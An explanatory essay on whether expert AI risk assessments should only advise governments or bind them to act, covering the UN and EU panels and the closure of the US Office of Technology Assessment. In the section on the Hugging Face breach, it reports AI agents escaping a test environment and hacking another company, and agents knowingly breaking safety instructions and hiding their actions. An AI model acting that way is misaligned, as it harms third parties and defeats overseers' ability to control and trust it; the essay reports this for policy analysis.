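# Should AI risk assessments advise policymakers or bind them to act?

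## What does it mean for a risk assessment to advise or to bind?

An AI risk assessment body is a standing expert institution that reports on what harm artificial intelligence may do and how likely that harm is. Its staff read the research, collect test results and judge how good the evidence is. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty experts, does this work worldwide. It published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and plans another report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. More than a hundred specialists contribute to a separate series, which governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In that series, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) makes no specific policy recommendations, and no government has to act when it is published.

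Governments could treat risk assessments as advice, or they could pass laws that attach consequences to a finding, so that a minister has to answer it, a parliament has to vote on it or a company has to hold back a product. The argument for attaching consequences is largely about timing. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for firm proof may leave people exposed, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise warns that clear proof may come too late to act on. The argument against is that the experts are unelected and that their job is to estimate dangers, not to choose what to do about them.

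### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment means judging what may happen and how likely it is, while risk management means deciding what to do about it. The split became standard through the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and the committee dealt mainly with chemicals that may cause cancer. Under its scheme, assessors work through up to four steps, asking whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting danger is, including the uncertainties. Managers then weigh the assessment against costs, engineering and politics, and choose a response. The committee wrote in the chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* that this choice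 "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built the book's principles into its practice.

The scheme also fits AI, though not perfectly. Suppose assessors warned of a 15% chance that within a year a public model will give novices serious help with a biological weapon. They would have to judge whether a model can help at all, how much it adds to an internet search, and how many people with a motive could get access. The estimate alone doesn't determine what anyone should do. A reader might conclude that companies should stop releasing such models, that firms selling synthetic DNA should screen their orders, or that the models are useful enough to justify the danger.

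The committee did not believe the line between the two jobs was clear, though. Where the science doesn't settle a question, assessors have to pick an assumption, and some assumptions are more cautious than others. In an example from the National Academies chapter, researchers used three formulas to estimate what dose of one nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was ninety times the lowest. Formulas of this kind can fit the experimental data about equally well, and the committee thought an experiment large enough to tell them apart was probably impossible. An assessor who picks a formula because it is cautious has made a policy choice, and a reader who sees only the final figure will not notice it.

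AI assessors have a similar problem. Laws and treaties make it risky to test directly whether a model helps novices build a weapon, so researchers often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and use the results to infer whether it would. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. They also cite experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures would still hold novices back. Two competent teams could plausibly read that evidence and reach estimates of 5% and 25%.

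The National Research Council committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents, but it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. It expected a separate body to be less responsive to what regulators needed and when, and noted that moving the work would not improve the underlying knowledge. The international AI bodies are separate in this way. A binding rule reconnects assessment and management, because someone decides in advance what action a finding will require.

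### Five degrees of force

That connection can be loose or tight. The table sets out five versions of it, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Degree of force | The rule | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Experts publish, and nobody has to respond | The matter ends there |
| Duty to respond | The recipient must answer, usually in public and by a deadline | The recipient is in breach, but the advice has no further effect |
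| Comply or explain | The recipient must follow the advice or publish reasons for departing from it | The recipient is in breach until it does one or the other |
| Default with override | The recommendation takes effect unless elected politicians vote it down or replace it | The recommendation takes effect |
| Automatic trigger | A stated finding sets off a stated action with no further decision | The action goes ahead |

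Suppose a country has a parliament, an AI regulator and a few companies whose models anyone can use, and its risk assessment body issues the 15% warning.

When a risk assessment is advisory, the body that produces it has finished its work once the document is online. The minister may read it, the regulator may open an inquiry and a company may add filters to its model. Any of them may also do nothing, and they need not tell anyone. If they ignore the warning, they face only the consequences that journalists, voters and opposition parties can impose.

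Under a duty to respond, the minister must answer the warning in writing to parliament within a set period, such as sixty days. She can still decline to act, and "We have read the warning and plan no action" would be enough. But her answer is public, and it will be on file if the danger turns out to be real.

A comply-or-explain rule requires someone to add a recommendation to the warning, because a regulator can't comply with a probability. For example, the assessment body might propose that companies withhold any model that scores too high on a biology test until outsiders have checked its safeguards. The assessors are then managing risk as well as assessing it. The regulator must impose the measure or publish its reasons for refusing, and in some legal systems a company or campaign group could challenge poor reasons in court.

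With a default and an override, the same recommendation goes to parliament and becomes binding after ninety days unless a majority votes it down or passes something else. The minister can block it only if she has the votes, and the regulator and the companies cannot block it at all. Opponents of action now have to find the parliamentary time and the majority, whereas under the weaker arrangements its supporters do. That could decide the outcome in a busy or evenly divided legislature.

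With an automatic trigger, the politicians made their decision before the warning existed. They passed a law saying that if the body puts the one-year chance of serious help at or above a threshold of 10%, companies must stop releasing new models above a certain capability until their safeguards pass a check. The body's estimate is 15%, so the companies have to stop. Nobody can veto this at that moment, although a company might persuade a court that the body broke its own procedures. Parliament can still change the law afterwards. The US Congress did something similar when it passed a law to keep saccharin on the market.

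The hidden choices inside an assessment, such as which substitute tests and assumptions to use, matter far more when the assessment is binding. If the law sets a 10% threshold, the difference between an estimate of 9% and one of 11% decides whether products launch, while it matters little if the assessment is only advisory. The people who make those choices are therefore close to choosing the result when the assessment binds.

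A threshold can also be something other than a probability, such as a company's inability to rule out danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the danger level in the company's policy. Bengio and colleagues recount that the company acted because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. A law could similarly require action whenever a company fails to show that a model is safe enough. This rule would be much stricter, because uncertainty would count against release.

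### What the duty is and who carries it

A procedural duty obliges somebody to answer, vote or publish, while a substantive duty obliges somebody to restrict, pause or ban. The duty to respond is purely procedural, and so is comply or explain, because the recipient can always choose to explain. A default with override combines both kinds of duty, because parliament must vote if it wants to stop the measure, and companies must obey the measure if parliament doesn't stop it.

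An automatic trigger can be of either type. Legislators who don't want an expert estimate to halt a product could instead require a parliamentary vote within thirty days of a finding of 10% or more. The trigger would be automatic, but every member could still vote no. People who call for "binding" assessments may mean this or a ban on releases, and the objections to the two are very different.

It also matters whom the law binds. EPA's *About Risk Assessment* lists federal and state officials, business leaders and private citizens among possible risk managers. For AI, the main parties the law could bind are legislatures, regulators and companies.

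A legislature is the hardest to bind, because it can usually repeal the law that created the duty, and courts are generally reluctant to tell elected members how to run their business. In practice, such a duty is enforced mainly through parliament's own rules and the embarrassment of breaking it. A regulator is easier to bind, because it has only the powers that legislators gave it and a court can check whether it followed its instructions. But if those powers don't include stopping a release, the regulator cannot comply with a recommendation to stop one. A statute or licence can bind a company, and companies can also make their own promises. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which safeguards each model capability requires. Most of these commitments are voluntary, so the companies can rewrite them.

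Assessors also come under more pressure when their findings have more force. Neutrality means setting out evidence and options without favouring a party, an interest or a course of action. Capture means the steering of a public body toward the interests of those it assesses or regulates and away from the public interest. A body that recommends a measure, as comply or explain requires, gives up some neutrality. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that experts lose credibility if governments are too involved in their work, but become irrelevant to policymakers if they are completely cut off. He also doubts that the UN panel can avoid industry influence, since four of its forty members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The panel only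 advises, and those four members' jobs would look more worrying if its findings could stop a product launch.

### Parliamentary technology offices as a precedent

Legislatures have been taking advice on new technologies for half a century. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely good and bad effects to inform political decisions, and a parliamentary technology office does this work for a legislature. The first and largest such office, the US Office of Technology Assessment, operated from 1972 to 1995. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) describes how European parliaments copied and adapted the idea. Europe's offices share a network, EPTA, whose *Organisational rules* require a full member to serve a parliament, work on technology assessment or something close to it, and have its own budget and secretariat. Twelve organisations currently qualify.

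These offices are a close precedent because their experts study technology whose effects are uncertain and report to politicians who are free to ignore them. The subject matter also overlaps. The German office has a project on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight, and a recent brief on how research may contribute to the spread of biological weapons. The offices' history is therefore good evidence of what advice can achieve by itself and how politicians treat advisers whose findings they dislike.

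It is weaker evidence about binding rules for AI, partly because AI advances so quickly. Technology assessors usually had months or years for a study. The UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it would grow between six and twenty-three times during an eighteen-month study. AI bodies have tried to work faster. The UN panel reports every year and can issue short briefs in between, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment cycle. But the Council on Foreign Relations article notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny, and the long cycles of the older panels leave time for extensive review. Rushed estimates are a poor basis for a ban, though they are tolerable as a basis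 for debate.

The offices also set no thresholds. A parliamentary study of antibiotic resistance or land use can describe the problem and the options without any of its figures triggering a legal consequence. So the offices' history cannot settle whether experts can estimate a probability well enough for a law to depend on it.

Technology offices rarely depended on a few companies for their evidence. A study of land use can draw on public statistics, universities and the people who live there. AI developers, by contrast, keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they have released. Outsiders can hardly build their own versions to check, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The body that issued the 15% warning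 would probably have relied on test results from the companies that the warning could restrict. Those companies risk little by sharing results with a body that only advises, but if a warning automatically triggered restrictions, an honest result could stop them from launching a model.

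## What can today's AI assessment bodies require anyone to do?

Of the main public bodies that assess AI risk, only the European Union's scientific panel can require a response to its warnings. The officials who receive a warning must decide within two weeks whether to act, and may choose to do nothing. The other bodies publish their findings and rely on others to act voluntarily.

| Body | Origin | Degree of force | What others must do |
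|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution A/RES/79/325 (2025) | Published advice | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit (2023) | Published advice | Nothing |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Commerce Department | Published advice | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government (2023) | Published advice | Nothing |
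| EU scientific panel | AI Act, Article 68 | Published advice, except for qualified alerts, which carry a duty to respond | The EU's AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert |

### The UN panel's mandate

A UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly created the panel through resolution A/RES/79/325 on 26 August 2025 and approved its forty members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

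The annual reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) describes the reports as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members can therefore explain how a danger arises and what has worked against similar dangers elsewhere, but it isn't their job to tell a government which measure to adopt. Their mandate is limited to what the Red Book calls risk assessment.

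The reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies and academics. Delegates had five days to read the panel's preliminary report, which came out on 1 July and warned mainly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to "act together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But governments did not have to read the report or explain why they disagreed with it.

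### How the climate and biodiversity panels differ

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, are advisory too. An IPCC report does not oblige any government to cut emissions. But governments help to choose both bodies' questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. The UN's AI panel has no equivalent stage and publishes its findings without UN review or approval.

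This makes the AI panel much faster. An IPBES cycle is shorter than the IPCC's but still takes about three years, partly because so many people have to read the drafts. Governments also approve IPCC summaries by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. Approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Under the same procedure, a paper about a safety failure at an American AI company would need the US government's consent.

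Government approval gives a summary political weight. A government that has reviewed and accepted a text will find it awkward to dismiss the findings a year later, whereas any government can dismiss the AI panel's findings by saying it never agreed to them. But past approval did not stop the White House from announcing in January 2026 that the United States would leave both the IPCC and IPBES.

When governments negotiated the AI panel, developing countries wanted a modest link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. This account comes from Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, so it may favour their side. He also calls the resolution vague, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left out how the panel should set its own rules.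 The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that decides matters such as conflicts of interest and how to approve a report. The AI panel can work faster without one, but if a government attacks a finding, the panel can't reply that it followed a procedure the government had accepted.

Independence from UN staff was less controversial. Governments wanted the staff to handle logistics and stay out of the content, and they were unwilling to give the logistics to the UN's digital technology office alone. That office now coordinates a secretariat that also includes staff from two other UN agencies, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

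### The International AI Safety Report and the national institutes

The International AI Safety Report has even less legal basis than the UN panel, since no treaty or statute backs it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the report, also co-chairs the UN panel and is listed among the EU panel's experts in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. This overlap probably helps the three bodies avoid contradicting one another by accident, but it also means that policymakers shouldn't treat their agreement as three independent opinions.

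The American and British institutes test models themselves as well as reading other people's research. The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the federal AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced systems for national security risks. CAISI has to do the testing, but the plan doesn't require developers to hand over a model or to delay a release if the results are bad.

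Britain set up its institute in 2023 as part of the government and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Parliament passed no law to create it, so it started without any power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Both institutes have relied on agreements with companies. These agreements can give their staff a closer look at a model than the UN panel gets from published research, but a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

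### The EU's qualified alert, step by step

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives outside experts a more formal role. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2026, the Commission appointed sixty experts to renewable two-year terms. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule would exclude the four UN panel members whose main jobs are at US technology firms.

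The panel mostly gives advice. It helps the AI Office decide how to classify and test models, and it supports national authorities that ask for help. But Article 90 of the Act lets it send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. The panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings extra safety duties for the company.

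The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the panel. If a few members suspect, for example, that a public model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, they can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If at least three members want a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair can ask the panel's secretariat to organise one, and the Commission has to publish its conclusions.

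Getting evidence from the company itself is harder, because the panel cannot demand documents directly. A rapporteur, a member the Commission has put in charge of a task, must first win the support of twenty members, a third of the panel. The rapporteur must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate, given the company's trade secrets. The Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company, and only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the documents it returns. The other fifty-seven members would have to vote on the alert without seeing them.

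At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must support an alert. Article 90 requires the alert to name a contact point at the company, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to estimate a probability or recommend a measure, so the experts stay closer to assessment than they would under a comply-or-explain rule.

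Once the alert arrives, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers. The deadline is two weeks, but it is flexible because the Office can ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, and three members of the panel then advise on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

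The Commission doesn't have to do anything beyond making this decision. It may demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it may require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market, but it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has found serious grounds for concern. The Commission can also use these powers without an alert. According to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that don't comply.

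A qualified alert therefore creates only a weak duty to respond. The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. It also requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material, but doesn't mention alerts or the Office's decisions about them. The minister in the earlier example had to put her refusal on the public record, whereas an official in Brussels might be able to close an alert without anyone outside the process finding out. Such confidentiality removes most of the duty's strength, which comes mainly from the threat of public embarrassment. There are still decent reasons to keep alerts confidential, since a published alert could show criminals which model to try, or damage a company over a suspicion that turns out to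 be wrong.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the panel has ever used the procedure. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its accounts of the panel's meetings in October and November 2026. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the rules don't clearly require the Commission to announce one.

The AI Office would also need people to deal with an alert. Stan put the unit that wields the new powers at 36 staff in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that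 ability, the Office could meet its two-week deadline and still have little evidence beyond the company's own claims.

### How the bodies reacted to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach is a useful test of the assessment bodies because it was public, serious, and the kind of danger they exist to assess.

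The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out in February, too early to cover the breach. The UN panel responded on 21 September, about two months after the breach, with its first thematic brief. The panel released it as an unedited advance version so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's main week. It concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had all been present in a real case: a goal that the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

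In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew only limited conclusions from one incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The panel reviewed methods used in other high-risk fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Its non-prescriptive role leaves it little room to give more direct advice. Neither OpenAI nor the US government had to respond to the brief.

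The EU had stronger powers, though its AI Office gained them only days after the breach became public. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, and on whether models were becoming harder to monitor. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk notes that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models, the most capable ones, are technically harder to monitor.

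On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. If it does, the EU will have taken more than four months to move from the breach to a formal case. That is slow for a technology that changes every few months, but no other body on the list could open a case.

The experts suggested questions, and the AI Office put them to the companies using its legal authority, so the experts' influence here didn't depend on a qualified alert. A company that ignores a formal request under the AI Act, or answers it with false information, risks a fine. If the experts had published the questions themselves, OpenAI could have left them unanswered. An advisory body can therefore have real effect if it works alongside a regulator that has legal powers and wants to listen. A qualified alert matters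 when the regulator is reluctant to look into a risk.

A more binding assessment wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach. The agents were being evaluated at OpenAI when it happened, so a trigger that only held back new releases would not have applied. The EU's existing powers may not cover such testing either. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption applies to it. If they are right, the Commission could struggle to act even on a unanimous alert about dangerous tests inside a company, because the Act would exempt those tests.

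### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Finland and Norway launched an appeal for stronger international control of the most capable models on the day the UN panel released its brief. Leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, were the first to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), along with the president of the European Commission. About thirty countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The Hague Insider reported in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) that neither the United States nor China had signed at the launch.

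The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

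The appeal has no legal force, and "explore" is weak wording. The institution could have some force if governments ever built it, but how much would depend on the task. Its standards would be advice until a treaty or national law adopted them. Verification would require legal compulsion, because inspectors would need access to models or computing centres, and somebody would have to make companies grant it. The power to convene states would work like an automatic trigger, requiring governments to meet if a model crossed the threshold but not to agree on anything.

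The appeal doesn't specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The UN panel synthesises existing research and doesn't run a testing laboratory, while the companies hold much of the evidence. The signatories address their demand for mandatory testing to companies, which can promise to test their models, but only a legislature can require testing by law.

During the same period, Canada suggested an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired and whose recommendations are not legally binding. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in pledging to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The promise to share warnings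 is only a pledge, but it could be quite useful in practice because the assessment bodies depend so heavily on what companies tell them.

President Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he accused its supporters of trying to "construct a globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the United States would monitor AI through its own Department of Justice. American officials had made the case in more detail before the appeal. Michael Kratsios, then head of the White House science office, told the Security Council in 2025 that the way forward lay in national independence and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In June 2026 Jacob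 Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

This view has a serious argument behind it. Americans can't vote out an international inspectorate the way they can a president whose AI policy they dislike, and many of the companies it would inspect are American. If AI brings the growth that its supporters expect, a mistaken international rule could be very expensive and hard to undo. These points are strongest against verification and binding standards, and much weaker against a body that can only call a meeting.

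Yet the United States also voted against the UN panel, which is purely advisory and cannot even do that. A government that opposes international oversight on principle may therefore not care much how weak the overseer is. China's behaviour suggests that other governments do care, since it voted for the advisory panel but was absent from the appeal for an institution with verification powers. The panel received 117 votes and the appeal has about thirty signatures, which also suggests this, although a General Assembly vote and a leader's personal signature aren't really comparable, and the appeal is still open.

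The EU renewed its push for global rules after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but would take time. Congress could pass domestic testing rules if it had the votes to override a veto, but it can't take the United States into a treaty without the president.

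## Why did the US Congress abolish its Office of Technology Assessment?

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 mainly because a new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own budget, and the office was easy to cut. Few members used its studies, and no step in passing a law depended on them. Critics also called the office redundant, slow and biased. Those complaints had some substance, but they dated from the 1970s and had not closed the office before. Even in 1995, a majority of the House of Representatives voted to keep about two thirds of its budget.

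### How the office worked

Congress wanted its own advisers because most of the government's scientists worked for the president. During the 1960s, congressional committees often had to judge a project on the word of the people who proposed it. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies" (quoted in Kunkle, 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*).

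Some business leaders feared that the office would become a regulator, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment". The bill's sponsors promised that the office would only supply information. Members of Congress also worried about losing power to it. The original bill put four presidential appointees on the governing board, but Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress. The House then passed the bill by 256 to 118, and President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972.

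Under the Act, a board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with each chamber's seats split equally between the parties. The director sat on the board but had no vote. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. A chair could make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, but an ordinary member of Congress had no right to request a study.

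For each major study, the staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, such as companies and campaign groups. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff wanted a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree, because the office alone was responsible for the conclusions. Outside experts then reviewed the draft, and the board decided whether to release it. The process usually took one to two years.

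OTA's reports compared options but did not recommend one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites Peter Blair, a former assistant director who wrote a history of the office, as saying that its designers intended this. Supporters had promised this during the 1972 debate, when members worried that the office would make policy for them. The Act called the findings "one factor" for Congress to consider, "whenever appropriate". The reports were therefore published advice, which has the weakest degree of force.

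The office produced about 750 publications in 23 years, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, when it had roughly 200 staff.

### Peterson, Gibbons and the choice of neutrality

Emilio Daddario, the former Connecticut congressman who had developed the idea of the office, became its first director. He had hoped it would warn Congress early about harmful technologies, but its board mostly wanted answers to questions that committees were already asking. When the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, proposed a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute before his own subcommittee, the board didn't want to wait a month for the outside advisory council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 as the council's role shrank.

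The board's involvement also damaged trust in the office. By 1977, board members had their own aides working inside the office, a New York Times columnist had accused Kennedy of taking it over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026).

Daddario resigned that year. His successor, Russell Peterson, was an environmentalist and former governor of Delaware who wanted to revive the early-warning idea. He drew up his own list of priorities for study and sought more input from citizens' groups such as the Sierra Club. The board did not want an office that set its own agenda, and Peterson left after barely a year.

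John Gibbons, a physicist who took over the office in 1979, surveyed committees every year about what they needed and kept out of partisan fights. The board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing panels. This approach worked well for more than a decade. In 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), the project attributed this largely to OTA avoiding firm stands on policy.

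Peterson's approach had an advantage, though, because advisers who wait for questions may say nothing about a danger that no committee has noticed. That is a serious weakness in an early-warning system. But Peterson could not make Congress accept warnings it hadn't requested, and Kunkle writes that Congress nearly eliminated the office during Peterson's tenure.

### How the office lost its funding

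Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and within weeks their Senate leaders proposed closing OTA. The House's 1996 spending bill for the legislative branch included no money for the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, tried to restore its funding. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a compromise that would move the work to the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, with a budget of $15 million.

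The House backed Houghton's compromise by 228 to 201 on 21 June 1995, but a second vote, on adding it to the bill, failed by 213 to 214. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democrats who were still trying to vote, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. After an angry scene on the floor, the leaders agreed to cancel the result. The House voted again the next day and passed the amendment by 220 to 204.

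The Congressional Record (1995) states that the House agreed to the amendment by 220 votes to 204, and lists the voters by name. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly wrote in 2020 that the amendment did not pass, although its report quotes a Senate committee that objected to the House's decision. The mistake may come from the cancelled vote of 213 to 214.

The Senate was less sympathetic to the office. On 20 July, senators from both parties proposed giving it $15 million while the Librarian of Congress planned its merger with two other agencies. The Senate rejected the proposal by 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single bill, and all but one of the likely Republican negotiators seemed to oppose the office. AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995)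 reported that the negotiators agreed on 27 July to close it. Members could now save OTA only by voting down the budget for the whole legislative branch, which few of them would do for one small office. OTA closed on 29 September.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill, said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. OTA covered some of the same subjects as those agencies but used different methods. The General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), mainly evaluated existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service gave members quick information. The National Academies studied technology in depth, but they usually told Congress what to do, and many members preferred a list of options.

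OTA's closure left a large gap in technology assessment, so duplication of other agencies' work is not a good explanation for why Congress abolished it. GAO published its first technology assessment only in 2002 and had completed just sixteen by April 2020, fewer than one a year. OTA had issued 750 publications. Many of those were short papers, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is still too large to suggest that other agencies were already doing OTA's work.

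Critics also complained, more fairly, that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee from 1995, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take eighteen months or more because the studies were comprehensive and the reviews rigorous. The staff partly made up for the delays with briefings, testimony and interim papers.

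Walker wanted OTA to do shorter studies tied to the yearly budget. But Kunkle, writing before the final votes, pointed out that such an office would hardly differ from the Congressional Research Service. A faster OTA would have been easier to accuse of duplicating work. Slowness also can't explain why Congress abolished the office in 1995 rather than earlier, since it had always been slow.

Critics had also long accused OTA of bias. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies focused on Kennedy's concerns and always matched his views. The worst dispute began in 1984, when OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper and kept it in print after they praised it.

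In one paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the missile shield and of revealing sensitive information. It also complained that the three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. According to Kunkle, the charge that OTA had exposed secrets did not hold up. Heritage wanted Congress to review the office but did not dismiss all of its work. The same paper said that OTA performed an important function and that its quality control seemed as careful as that of Congress's other support agencies.

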